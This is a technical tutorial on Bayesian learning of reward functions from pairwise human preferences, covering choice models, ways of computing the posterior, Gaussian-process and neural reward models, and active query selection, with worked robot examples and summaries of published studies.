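Setting the reward of a reference option to zero fixes the level of the rewards. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) do this in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* for a nonlinear reward function with a Gaussian process prior. Subtracting a constant from a reward function never changes the preferences it encodes, so they say that this step adds no assumption, but it does change their prior. Before any answers, the reward difference between the reference and a very different path has a variance of 1, whereas the same Gaussian process without a reference would give it a variance of 2.

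In a model with a separate score per option, researchers can make the scores add up to zero instead of fixing the score of one reference option. Wu and colleagues recommend this because it minimizes the total variance of the estimated scores. If few people have compared the reference with other options, the uncertainty about it spreads to every other score. The choice of constraint affects only how the uncertainty is reported, since the differences between scores are equally uncertain either way.

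Setting the reference outcome's reward to zero leaves the scale of the rewards undetermined. Fixing the reward of a second outcome would determine it, just as the freezing and boiling points of water once defined the Celsius scale. For example, the robot could give "no coffee" a reward of 0 and "coffee delivered safely" a reward of 1. More often, researchers restrict w or fix β.

- Bıyık and Sadigh limit the length of w to at most 1.
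- Shen and colleagues require the weights to be positive and add up to 1, which works when the designer knows that more of each feature is better.
- According to Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, many earlier papers simply omit β, which sets it to 1.

Normalizing the features makes any of these conventions easier to interpret but can't replace them. Katz and colleagues scale their driving features so that none exceeds 1 in magnitude when averaged over a trajectory. Shen and colleagues divide each feature difference by its largest component. This turns both (2, −1) and (8, −4) into (1, −0.5), so the two queries from the worked example would produce the same update. A mistaken answer to a lopsided query then does no more damage than a mistaken answer to a close one. However, the model can no longer represent that lopsided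 queries are easier to answer.

Fixing β and bounding w at the same time can prevent the model from representing a very reliable user. With β = 1 and the length of w at most 1, the model can assign a probability of at most 67% to choosing the long way round in the original coffee query, where the difference was (0.4, −0.6). Shen and colleagues calculate that fixing β at 1 in their system would restrict all choice probabilities to between 27% and 73%.

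More answers don't fix this, and the error affects the direction of w as well as its length. Suppose a user has w = (1, 2) and β = 3, and the robot asks equally often about two pairs of paths, one differing by one unit of speed and the other by one unit of clearance. The user picks the faster path 95.3% of the time and the path with more clearance 99.8% of the time. A robot with both restrictions can't match either figure. Its best fit is roughly w = (0.67, 0.74), so it estimates that clearance matters 1.1 times as much as speed, when the true ratio is 2.

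### Learning β along with the weights

The alternative is to restrict only w and treat β as another unknown. The robot then keeps a joint posterior over both:

p(w, β | answers) ∝ P(answers | w, β) · p(w) · p(β)

To make decisions about paths, it averages over β to get a posterior over w alone.

Treating β as uncertain makes a surprising answer less damaging. In the (8, −4) query, the user picks B by accident. If the robot gives β = 0.25 and β = 1 equal prior probability, the likelihood of B for a user who cares only about speed, with weights (1, 0), is 11.9% if the user answers carelessly (β = 0.25) and 0.03% if β = 1, which averages to 6.0%. The posterior probability of (1, 0) is then 5.4%, compared with 0.03% when β was fixed at 1.

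However, recovery is hardly faster. If the user then picks A from the (2, −1) query every time, (1, 0) takes the lead after 17 answers instead of 19. The long run of identical answers suggests that the user is reliable, which again makes the earlier slip harder to explain.

Whether the robot can learn β depends on which queries it asks. Repeating a query is one way to measure reliability, but contradictions between different queries also provide evidence. With two features, ten queries with different boundaries, fixed in advance, divide the possible weights into 20 sectors. An error-free user can therefore produce only 20 of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten answers. Someone who answers at random has a 2% chance of producing one of them, so ten consistent answers are strong evidence of a careful user. With four features, there are typically 260 error-free sequences, and a random chooser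 produces one about a quarter of the time. With ten features, every sequence can be consistent, so consistent answers are no evidence of a careful user.

Questions that always split the remaining weights in half have the same drawback. Averaged over the prior, an error-free user gives any given sequence of ten answers with probability 1/1,024, and so does a user who flips a coin. So although these questions narrow down w fastest when the answers are perfect, they are poor for testing whether the answers are accurate.

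The prior on β therefore matters a lot when there are few answers. As long as some weights fit every answer, raising β improves the best fit, and only the prior stops the estimate from growing without limit. Shen and colleagues use a log-normal prior on τ = 1/β, which keeps β positive. Its median corresponds to β = 0.5, and 95% of its probability lies between about β = 0.07 and 3.6. With their normalized differences, a person would choose the higher-reward option at most 62% of the time at the median β and 97% at the upper end.

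Shen and colleagues tested the joint posterior on simulated users drawn from their own model and prior. Its 90% intervals for w/τ, the product βw that choices can determine, contained the true values 88.9% of the time after ten comparisons and 89.2% after 25. This is a good check of the calculations, but not of whether the intervals are right for real people. In separate tests with language models playing users, the blended models beat an equal-weight blend after 100 answers per user, winning 92%, 77% and 64% of decided comparisons on three tasks. A maximum-likelihood fit of the same preference model often produced outputs that the simulated users liked even more, but its weights varied more between samples of answers. So the main advantages of the joint posterior in this study were stability and a measure of uncertainty.

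Ghosal and colleagues estimated β separately, in a calibration phase. They told each person which reward to pursue, collected feedback, and chose the β that best explained it. Their simulated robots then learned new rewards from five pieces of feedback each. When the simulated users were very unreliable, fitting β worked much better than setting it to 1, and nearly as well as using the true value. In a study with seven people, fitting made little difference for comparisons, because people answered them almost perfectly. It helped more with demonstrations, which the researchers had deliberately made difficult. Calibration assumes that people can pursue an assigned reward as reliably as their own, which Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge may be hard to arrange.

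They also found that overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. The likelihood the model assigns to a mistake falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the (8, −4) example, doubling β from 1 to 2 reduces the likelihood of the slip from about 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 9 million. They recommend erring on the low side, which is sensible when the robot has only five answers to learn from.

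But a low β can also mislead the robot, even when the person never makes a mistake. Ghosal and colleagues offer a proof that the true reward then has the highest likelihood whatever β the robot assumes, but the earlier example with two repeated questions is a counterexample. If the user with w = (1, 2) never erred, each question would get the same answer every time. A robot that assumes β = 1 and limits the length of w to 1 would find that equal weights fit best. After 100 answers to each question, it would consider them about 35 times as plausible as weights in the true ratio. The answers show only that the user likes both speed and clearance, so the robot would be confident about a ratio for which it had no evidence.

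## Computing the posterior for real reward functions

With three candidate weight vectors, Bayes' rule takes a few multiplications and a division. Real weights vary continuously, so the constant in the denominator becomes an integral over every possible w. A sum over a grid of weights can approximate this integral, but with 100 values per weight, two features need 10,000 grid points, four need 100 million, and ten need 10²⁰. Beyond a few features, a robot has to concentrate its computation on plausible weights or approximate the posterior with a simpler formula.

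### Why the posterior is not Gaussian

A Gaussian posterior would be ideal because a mean and a covariance matrix describe it completely. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is quadratic. If the user could report each reward difference as a number with Gaussian error, the log-likelihood would be quadratic too. Adding it to a Gaussian log-prior would give another quadratic, so the posterior would be Gaussian.

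A choice shows only which option seemed better, so its log-likelihood is almost flat where the weights strongly predict that choice. As the weights favour the rejected option more strongly, the log-likelihood falls linearly for Bradley-Terry and roughly quadratically for Thurstone. Neither curve is quadratic overall, so a Gaussian prior gives a skewed posterior, with a short tail towards the weights that the choice contradicts. This holds for Thurstone even though its noise is Gaussian, because the likelihood is an area under the Gaussian curve rather than its height.

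### A single peak

Both likelihoods are log-concave in the weights of a linear reward function, meaning that their logarithms are concave. If the prior is also log-concave, then so is the posterior, which is useful because a log-concave function can't have separate peaks.

- For Bradley-Terry, the second derivative of ln logistic(x) is −logistic(x)·(1 − logistic(x)), which is always negative.
- For Thurstone, the second derivative of ln Φ(z) is −r(z)·(r(z) + z), where r(z) = φ(z)/Φ(z). This is clearly negative when z is zero or positive. When z is negative, the earlier tail bound, Φ(z) ≤ φ(z)/|z|, means that r(z) is at least |z|, so the expression can't be positive.

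Because Δ is a linear function of w, both log-likelihoods are also concave in w. A sum of concave functions is concave, so the total log-likelihood is concave for any number of answers. The log-posterior is also concave if the prior is Gaussian, or uniform over weights of length at most 1.

As a result, a program that keeps increasing the posterior density will find the most plausible weights from any starting point, and a sampling program can't get trapped on one peak and miss another.

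Some natural extensions lose this guarantee. If β is unknown, the likelihood depends on the product βw, which isn't linear in β and w together. A fixed error rate also breaks log-concavity. If it gives every answer a probability of at least 5%, the log-likelihood is bounded below, and a concave function on the whole line can't be bounded below unless it is constant. Conflicting answers can then produce separate peaks.

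### Metropolis-Hastings sampling

Metropolis-Hastings sampling produces a long list of weight vectors in which each region appears in proportion to its posterior probability. It works the same way for both links:

1. Start from any weights w.
2. Propose new weights w′ by adding a small random step to w.
3. Compute the prior times the likelihood of all the answers, at w′ and at w, and divide the first by the second.
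4. If the ratio is at least 1, move to w′. Otherwise, move with probability equal to the ratio, and stay at w if the move fails.
5. Add the current weights to the list and return to step 2.

The difficult integral cancels from the ratio in step 3, so the method never has to compute it. Suppose both weights have independent standard normal priors, β = 1, and the user has picked B from the query with a feature difference of (2, −1). The likelihood of that answer is 0.731 at w = (0, 1) and 0.332 at w′ = (0.7, 0.7). The prior densities are almost the same, so the program accepts a proposed move from w to w′ 46% of the time, and it always accepts the reverse move.

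The robot can then estimate any quantity by averaging over the list. Wilson and colleagues' query methods likewise needed only sampled policies. With 100 independent samples, the error in a weight's estimated mean is typically a tenth of that weight's posterior standard deviation. But successive samples resemble each other, so the list has to be longer than that. The step size also needs tuning, because the program explores slowly if steps are too small and rejects nearly every proposal if they are too large. Durante (2018), in *Conjugate Bayes for probit regression via unified skew-normals*, notes that the method explores poorly when there are many coefficients. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to make longer moves, tends to require a lot of computation in that case.

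### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature at the peak. Let d be the features of the chosen option minus those of the rejected one, so that w·d is positive when w favours the user's choice. Each answer contributes the following to the gradient of the log-posterior and to its curvature (minus the matrix of second derivatives):

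| | Bradley-Terry, x = βw·d | Thurstone, z = w·d/(√2·s) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | β·(1 − logistic(x))·d | r(z)/(√2·s)·d |
| Curvature | β²·logistic(x)·(1 − logistic(x))·ddᵀ | r(z)·(r(z) + z)/(2s²)·ddᵀ |

Here ddᵀ is the matrix of products of the entries of d. A Gaussian prior with mean zero and covariance Σ₀ adds −Σ₀⁻¹w to the gradient and Σ₀⁻¹ to the curvature. The program sums all the contributions, multiplies the total gradient by the inverse of the total curvature, and adds the result to w. It repeats this until the gradient is zero. The final w is the mean of the Gaussian approximation to the posterior, and the inverse of the curvature at that w is its covariance.

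The table shows how well this works after one answer, with the same prior as before. The user picked B from the (2, −1) query, and the figures describe the robot's belief about B's reward advantage over A. The Thurstonian model uses the matched scale.

| | Bradley-Terry, mean | Bradley-Terry, standard deviation | Thurstone, mean | Thurstone, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0 | 2.24 | 0 | 2.24 |
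| Exact posterior | 1.41 | 1.73 | 1.42 | 1.73 |
| Laplace approximation | 1.18 | 1.62 | 1.20 | 1.67 |

The Laplace approximation underestimates the mean because the posterior is skewed towards weights that strongly favour B, which pulls the mean above the peak. The error is larger for lopsided queries. If the user picks B from the (8, −4) query, the exact mean under Bradley-Terry is 7.0, while the Laplace approximation gives 3.2. That answer nearly eliminates one half of the prior and barely changes most of the other half, so the peak is close to the boundary and far from the mean.

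With many answers, the posterior becomes narrower and closer to a Gaussian, and the error shrinks. If a robot asks only ten questions, the posterior may still be far from Gaussian and the error may still be large.

### Expectation propagation

Expectation propagation also produces a Gaussian, but it matches means and variances instead of the peak. It replaces each answer's likelihood with a Gaussian factor and improves these factors one at a time:

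1. Start with the prior and a flat factor for every answer.
2. Remove one answer's factor from the current approximation.
3. Multiply what remains by that answer's true likelihood, and compute the mean and variance of the result.
4. Choose a new Gaussian factor that gives the approximation the same mean and variance.
5. Go through all the answers repeatedly until the factors stop changing.

Each likelihood depends only on w·d, so step 3 is a one-dimensional problem even when w has many dimensions. Thurstone's model has a formula for it. If w·d has mean m and variance v before the true likelihood is included, its new mean is m + v·r(z)/√(v + 2s²), with z = m/√(v + 2s²). In the example, m = 0 and v = 5, so the new mean is 1.42, which matches the exact value in the table. With a single answer, the method always returns the exact mean and variance. Under Bradley-Terry, the program has to compute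 the mean and variance numerically, which is easy in one dimension.

With several answers the result is no longer exact, but according to Bıyık and colleagues it is more accurate than the Laplace approximation, though slower in practice. Fasano, Anceschi and colleagues (2023) show in *Efficient computation of predictive probabilities in probit models via expectation propagation* that, for a probit model with p weights and n answers, the computation for one pass grows in proportion to p·n times the smaller of p and n. A household robot with four features and ten answers needs only a trivial amount of computation per pass.

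### Samplers with auxiliary variables

Another kind of sampler adds an unobserved variable for each answer, chosen so that the weights would have a Gaussian posterior if these variables were known. The sampler alternates between drawing the variables and drawing the weights. It needs no step size and accepts every draw.

For the Thurstonian model, the extra variable is the difference between the user's two impressions. Albert and Chib introduced the method in 1993:

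1. For each answer, draw the perceived advantage g of the chosen option from a Gaussian with mean w·d and variance 2s², keeping only positive values, since the user picked that option.
2. Draw w from the Gaussian posterior that would follow if the user had reported these values of g. Its covariance is V = (Σ₀⁻¹ + Σ ddᵀ/(2s²))⁻¹ and its mean is V·Σ g·d/(2s²), where both sums run over the answers.

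The same idea is awkward with logistic noise, because step 2 no longer gives a Gaussian. For almost two decades, statisticians used approximations or a second layer of extra variables. Polson, Scott and Windle (2012), in *Bayesian inference for logistic models using Pólya-Gamma latent variables*, found a different kind of variable that makes the logistic sampler as simple as Albert and Chib's. It starts from the identity

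logistic(x) = e^(x/2)/(e^(x/2) + e^(−x/2)) = ½·e^(x/2)·(1/cosh(x/2))

They constructed a distribution, called Pólya-Gamma, for a positive variable ω such that the average of e^(−ωx²/2) is exactly 1/cosh(x/2). For a known ω, the log-likelihood of an answer is x/2 − ωx²/2 plus a constant. This is quadratic in x, and therefore in w. The sampler again has two steps:

1. For each answer, draw ω from the Pólya-Gamma distribution with parameters 1 and x = βw·d.
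2. Draw w from a Gaussian with covariance V = (Σ₀⁻¹ + β²·Σ ω·ddᵀ)⁻¹ and mean V·(β/2)·Σ d.

Given ω, each answer acts as a numerical measurement of x with value 1/(2ω) and variance 1/ω. On average, ω is 0.25 when x = 0 and about 0.06 when x = 8, so an answer that the current weights predict confidently gives a much noisier measurement.

Although a Pólya-Gamma variable is an infinite sum of gamma variables, Polson and colleagues draw one exactly, using a method that accepts at least 99.9% of its internal proposals. In their benchmarks, the resulting sampler came a close second to a carefully tuned form of Metropolis-Hastings on simple models with plenty of data, and was the most efficient in nearly all other cases. They cite a proof by Choi and Hobert that the sampler converges at a geometric rate from any starting point. The sampler is still used, for example in *Bayesian Latent Class Regression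 and Variable Selection* (2025), which analyses data on sleep patterns.

Durante notes that both samplers can move slowly between values of the weights, especially when one outcome is much more common than the other.

### An exact posterior for Thurstone

Durante proved that a Gaussian prior and a probit likelihood give a posterior from a known family, the unified skew-normal distributions. For a prior with mean zero, its density is

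p(w | answers) = N(w; 0, Σ₀)·Φ(w·d₁/(√2·s))·…·Φ(w·dₙ/(√2·s))/P(answers)

The numerator follows from Bayes' rule. The result is useful because the denominator is also a known function, the probability that n correlated Gaussian variables are all positive. These variables are the perceived advantages g from Albert and Chib's sampler, before the robot knows the user's choices. After one answer, the denominator is ½, and the posterior is an ordinary skew-normal distribution, a Gaussian density multiplied by 2Φ(w·d/(√2·s)).

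The formula also leads to a better sampler, one that produces independent samples. For each sample, a program can draw all the values of g together from a Gaussian restricted to positive values and then draw w once, instead of alternating between g and w.

*Bayesian conjugacy in probit, tobit, multinomial probit and extensions* (2022) shows that a prior from the skew-normal family also gives a posterior from that family. The robot can therefore update after every answer and still have an exact posterior.

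The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of answers, because the method uses a Gaussian with one dimension per answer. Durante considers the method practical for up to a few hundred observations, with any number of coefficients. That suits preference learning, where even the drivers in Katz and colleagues' study answered only a hundred queries each. No comparable formula is in general use for the logistic link.

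### Predicting the next choice

To predict an answer, the robot has to average the choice probability over its belief about w. Suppose that belief is Gaussian, so that the reward difference Δ between two new paths has mean m and variance v. Under Thurstone's model, the user's perceived difference is Δ plus noise with variance 2s². The sum of the two is Gaussian with variance v + 2s², so

P(A chosen) = Φ(m/√(2s² + v))

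Uncertainty about the weights thus has the same effect as extra noise in the user's choices and pulls the predicted probability towards one half. Chu and Ghahramani use this formula to make predictions.

The logistic average has no closed form. Users of Bradley-Terry can average over posterior samples, integrate numerically over Δ, or replace the logistic curve with the matched Gaussian curve. With β = 1, the last option gives Φ(m/√(1.702² + v)). In the table's Laplace approximation, B's advantage has mean 1.18 and standard deviation 1.62. With these values, both the formula and numerical integration give a 69.2% probability that the user will pick B again. Using only the mean would give 76%.

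The larger error here comes from the Laplace approximation. Under the exact posterior, the probability is 72% with either link.

### Does probit suit Bayesian work better?

We can use the methods above to check the argument in *CUPID in the Model Zoo* that probit measures uncertainty better than Bradley-Terry and keeps it well calibrated.

| | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| Single peak with linear weights | Yes | Yes |
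| Metropolis-Hastings | Works | Works |
| Laplace approximation | Works | Works |
| Expectation propagation | One-dimensional numerical integrals | Formulas |
| Auxiliary-variable sampler | Pólya-Gamma variables | Truncated normals |
| Exact posterior family | None in general use | Unified skew-normal |
| Prediction from a Gaussian belief | Numerical integral or accurate shortcut | Formula |

The claim would have been fairer before 2012. Polson and colleagues write that Bayesian logistic regression had long been recognized as hard, and that the lack of a simple method had kept non-statisticians from adopting it, while Bayesian probit models were common in political science and market research. Their Pólya-Gamma variables removed most of that difficulty, including for Gaussian process models. They found their method's advantage over other logistic samplers especially large for those models.

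The probit likelihood's remaining advantage is convenience. It has formulas where the logistic needs a one-dimensional integral, though a computer can evaluate that integral almost instantly. The probit also has an exact posterior. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* uses the prediction formula but calls the posterior intractable and applies a Laplace approximation, which would work just as well with a logistic likelihood.

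A formula can only ensure that the robot computes its model's predictions correctly. Those predictions are calibrated if they match how often people pick each option, which depends on how people choose. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstonian links predict almost the same choices, so they should be about equally well calibrated.

### Gaussian processes for curved rewards

A linear reward can't represent the preferences of a user who likes the cup to pass 30 centimetres from the laptop and dislikes both smaller and larger distances. If the reward increases with distance, the best path is always the one that keeps the cup farthest from the laptop. The designer could add a feature for closeness to 30 centimetres, but would have to know the preference in advance.

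A Gaussian process avoids this by treating the reward of every path as unknown. Before any answers, the rewards of any set of paths have a joint Gaussian distribution, and a kernel function sets the covariance between each pair. A common choice is

k(ψ, ψ′) = exp(−θ·|ψ − ψ′|²)

where θ controls how quickly the reward can change as the features change. With θ = 5, the correlation between the rewards of the straight path and the long way round, with features (0.9, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.8), is 0.07. For two paths that differ only by 0.1 in speed, it is 0.95. An answer about one path therefore tells the robot a lot about similar paths and little about very different ones.

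The unknowns are now the rewards f of the paths in the queries, and Δ = f(A) − f(B) is linear in them. The posterior therefore still has a single peak, as Chu and Ghahramani proved for the probit link, and all the methods for linear weights still apply. Benavoli (2024) reports in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* that the exact posterior with a probit likelihood is a skew version of a Gaussian process, from which a program can sample without rejecting draws.

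The main drawback is computation time. The calculation uses a matrix with a row and a column for every distinct path, so it takes about eight times as long when the number of paths doubles. Benavoli notes that standard approximations can make the time grow only linearly by summarizing the data with a smaller set of points. The number of comparisons matters less, because repeated comparisons of the same paths don't enlarge the matrix. The robot also has to learn θ, or its designer has to choose it. Chu and Ghahramani set such parameters by maximizing an approximation to the probability of the observed answers.

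Bıyık and colleagues tested the approach in 2020 with a robot arm that played a version of mini-golf. Each of ten users gave eight targets different scores, from 2 to 9. The robot wasn't given the scores or the targets' locations, and had to learn the reward as a function of the speed and angle of its shot. It learned three models for each user, each from 15 queries, and the researchers tested the predictions on five more queries chosen at random. The users then watched the best shot according to each model and rated it from 1 to 9.

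| Model | Queries | Accuracy on test queries | Average user rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Chosen to be informative | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| Linear reward | Chosen to be informative | 0.62 | 3.4 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 0.62 | 5.1 |

The differences between the first model and the other two were statistically significant, although the test set contained only 50 answers in total. The task was also a poor fit for a linear reward. A linear function of speed and angle is always highest at an extreme, so it could never give the highest reward to a shot at a target in the middle. This probably explains why the linear model earned much lower ratings than the Gaussian process with random queries, even though the two predicted choices equally well. Accuracy averages over all kinds of pairs, while the rating depends only on the shot that the model scores highest.

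In simulations where the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process eventually caught up. A Gaussian process is therefore a reasonable choice when the designer doubts that a linear reward is adequate and can ask more questions.

The method works best with a small number of features. Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*, use it to tune a self-driving car's trajectory planner to a passenger's taste. They ask the passenger fewer questions by combining the passenger's choices with numerical scores that approximate driving quality and are easier to obtain.

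### Neural reward models

A neural network can learn its own features from raw states or text, but even a small one with 17 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units has 5,377 parameters. A Gaussian approximation to their posterior needs a covariance matrix with about 29 million entries, and this number grows with the square of the number of parameters. The posterior also no longer has a single peak. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their connections, gives different parameters but the same reward function, so every peak has an enormous number of copies. A sampler would have to explore this posterior again after every answer.

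*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) reduces the problem by letting the parameters vary in only 200 directions. Its method, PreferenceEKF, first trains the network on eight labelled comparisons and extracts the main directions in which the parameters change during training. It then keeps a Gaussian belief over positions along these directions and updates it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements. The covariance matrix now has 40,000 entries, and the method doesn't need to revisit old answers.

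To apply the filter, Zhou and Biyik replace the Bradley-Terry curve with a straight line near the current estimate and treat the answer as a measurement with Gaussian noise. As a result, the filter multiplies each update by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the user's answer. When p is 1 in 150, this factor is less than 0.007, so the model hardly changes. Under the true Bradley-Terry likelihood, such an answer would have almost the largest effect any answer can have. The filter is therefore less vulnerable to accidental taps, but slow to correct the model when it is confidently wrong.

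PreferenceEKF was compared with four other methods on 12 simulated control tasks, including running, twirling a pen with a robotic hand and navigating a maze. Each method received 60 queries, which a program answered according to the Bradley-Terry model, making mistakes on roughly 5% to 15% of them. PreferenceEKF took an average of 12.1 minutes, compared with 354.6 minutes for a Laplace approximation over the whole network and 780.2 minutes for a sampler restricted to the network's last layer. Part of the gap arises because the baselines retrain on all earlier answers after every query.

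PreferenceEKF's clearest benefit is speed. It predicted held-out answers significantly better than three of the alternatives, but only about as well as the last-layer sampler. Choosing informative queries gave it no significant advantage over choosing them at random. None of the methods predicted real labels from crowd workers well, possibly because the workers had different preferences.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) trains a language model to output a distribution over one choice probability instead of a posterior over parameters. The model reads some example comparisons, a new prompt and two responses, then outputs a Beta distribution, which covers numbers between 0 and 1, for the probability that the first response is preferred. The mean μ of this distribution follows the Bradley-Terry formula, and a second output, τ,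 controls how concentrated it is. Changing the examples changes the prediction without retraining.

The training objective rewards the model for giving the observed choice a high probability and penalizes it for departing from a uniform distribution, with a penalty weight of λ/N, where N is the number of examples. Hong and colleagues prove that for a single comparison the best output is τ = 2 + N/λ, with μ = (1 + N/λ)/(2 + N/λ). With λ = 0.1, the setting they prefer, μ is 0.92 with one example and 0.99 with eight. This is the Beta distribution that Bayes' rule would give after 10N independent wins for the preferred response, starting from a uniform prior. The training target for the model's confidence thus depends on the designers' choice of λ, so it would be risky to read τ as a measure of how much information the examples contain.

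On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses, the new method's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model scored 70.2% without any examples, so the new method only matched it on standard preferences. Its advantage is that it can adapt when preferences differ from those in the training data. When the examples favoured more harmful or dishonest responses, it followed the reversed preference in up to 89% of cases, which a fixed reward model can't do.

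Hong and colleagues also reversed varying proportions of the examples and checked whether the model's choices shifted by the same proportion. On moral dilemmas, the average gap was 9.9 percentage points with eight examples and 7.6 with 64. In a separate comparison with 32 examples, the gap was 10 points for the full method, 25 without the penalty and 26 for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same examples. Switching to a Beta distribution without the penalty made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the penalty.

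They also used the model as the reward to train a small language model in mathematics. The language model then solved 53.8% of the problems in a standard set of 500, compared with 51.4% when the reward came from an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and 50.4% when it came from checking the final answers. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. With λ = 0.5, the language model solved 50.2%.

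## Choosing the next question to ask

A robot can use its posterior to predict the answer to a query, and so judge whether the query is worth asking. If every plausible set of weights predicts the same answer, the question wastes the user's time. Finding the best sequence of questions is NP-hard, so robots usually choose greedily. They score many candidate queries, ask the one with the highest score, update the posterior and repeat.

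### Volume removal

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, proposed a score that became popular in robotics. Think of the prior as a solid with a volume of 1. Multiplying it by the likelihood of an answer shrinks it, and dividing by the constant in Bayes' rule restores its volume to 1. The volume removed is the loss before this rescaling. For answer A, it is E[1 − P(A chosen | w)], where E is the average over the robot's current belief. Since the robot doesn't know which answer it will get, it plans for the less helpful one and looks for the query that maximizes

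min{E[1 − P(A chosen | w)], E[1 − P(B chosen | w)]}

*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) averages the volume removed over the two possible answers instead of using the smaller of the two volumes. For pairs, both criteria rank queries the same way as long as the probabilities of A and B add up to 1. If people never made mistakes, the volume removed would be the share of weights that an answer eliminates, and the best query would cut the belief in half.

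The 2017 method starts from the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 but, as Bıyık and Sadigh explain, speeds up sampling by replacing the probability of A with min(1, e^Δ) and the probability of B with min(1, e^(−Δ)). This approximation equals 1 for every w that favours the user's choice and falls exponentially for the others. It isn't a true probability, because the values for A and B add up to more than 1. But it is always between one and two times the logistic probability, so after one answer the odds between two values of w differ from the Bradley-Terry odds by at most a factor of two. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) still uses this approximation and describes it as log-concave. The logistic likelihood is also log-concave, so the only advantage is simpler arithmetic.

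Sadigh and colleagues tested the method on simulated driving, where each query showed two trajectories of a car on a road with other vehicles. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, explains that the program generates these trajectories by continuous optimization instead of picking them from a list. The method approached the true reward faster than two alternatives, one that did not select its queries actively and one that did not synthesize them. In a study with people, the learned reward functions were similar across participants. The participants may have liked similar driving, or the features may have been too coarse to capture their differences.

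Greedy volume removal is also guaranteed to remove at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy, using at most ln(1/ε) times as many queries. Removing 95% as much volume, for example, takes at most about three times as many queries. This guarantee is useful only if removing volume means learning about the reward.

### Why showing the same path twice scores highest

For every w, the logistic probabilities of A and B add up to 1, so the two averages in the formula, E[1 − P(A chosen | w)] and E[1 − P(B chosen | w)], also add up to 1. The smaller average therefore can't exceed ½. If both options are the same path, then Δ = 0 and both probabilities are ½ for every w, so both averages are ½, which is the highest score any query can get.

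The answer to this query reveals nothing about the user, because it halves the plausibility of every w. This counts as removing half the volume, but rescaling then restores the original distribution.

Bıyık and colleagues proved this in 2019 for queries with any number of options. They argue that volume removal works in practice because the search often gets stuck on other queries that are local optima and happen to be informative.

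The proof doesn't apply to the 2017 stand-in, because its values for the two answers don't add up to 1. For two identical paths, min(1, e^0) is 1 for both answers, so neither answer removes any volume. A robot that also uses the stand-in to score queries would rank the identical pair last.

### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues recommend information gain instead. Let h(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p), the uncertainty in bits about an event with probability p. It is 1 bit at p = ½ and 0 when the outcome is certain. Then

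information gain = h(E[P(A chosen | w)]) − E[h(P(A chosen | w))]

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the person's own expected uncertainty about the answer, which would remain even if the robot knew w. The difference is the expected reduction in the robot's uncertainty about w.

Suppose the robot assigns probability 1/2 to the user caring only about speed, w = (1, 0), and 1/2 to the user caring only about clearance, w = (0, 1). As before, speed is in tenths of a metre per second, clearance is in tens of centimetres, and β = 1. The table shows three scores for each of five queries, which are worst-case volume removal with the logistic likelihood, worst-case volume removal with the stand-in, and information gain.

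| Path A compared with path B | P(A chosen), speed user | P(A chosen), clearance user | Volume removed, logistic | Volume removed, stand-in | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s faster, 30 cm closer | 95% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| 0.4 m/s faster, 10 cm closer | 98% | 27% | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 m/s faster, 1 cm closer | 52% | 48% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| The same path | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
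| 0.3 m/s faster, 30 cm farther away | 95% | 95% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The first query is easy for either user, and the answer will probably reveal which user the robot has. The third is a toss-up for both. Logistic volume removal gives these two queries the same score, but information gain is about 400 times higher for the first. Logistic volume removal also ranks the identical paths above the second query, even though the second query is quite informative. The last query is easy but useless, because both users would give the same answer. With the stand-in, volume removal ranks the queries in the same order as information gain in this example.

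Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. If every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally plausible, volume removal leads the robot to ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. This question divides the possible speeds in half, but few people could tell the two apart.

Both criteria take similar amounts of computation, since each needs only the choice probabilities under the sampled weights. But the user still has to wait during sampling and scoring. Bıyık and Sadigh reduce the delay by choosing ten queries at once. The ten highest-scoring queries may be nearly identical, so their successive elimination method starts with the top 200, finds the two with the most similar feature differences, drops the lower-scoring one, and repeats until ten are left. Their original version used a criterion related to volume removal, while the 2024 paper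 uses information gain.

### Tests in simulation and with people

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, a car driving near another vehicle, a robot tossing an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm reaching past obstacles. For each task, they drew 100 sets of true weights at random and simulated users who chose according to the Bradley-Terry model. The robot picked each query from 500,000 candidates. It learned faster with information gain on all four tasks, with or without the "about equal" option. The simulated users also gave far fewer wrong answers with information gain than with volume removal, especially early on, and slightly fewer than with random queries.

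Fifteen people then took part in the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 took part in the experiment with a real Fetch robot. Participants first ranked the features by importance, to encourage consistent answers. Each then answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one.

- On a seven-point scale, participants rated the information gain questions as easier to answer in all three settings (p < 0.005).
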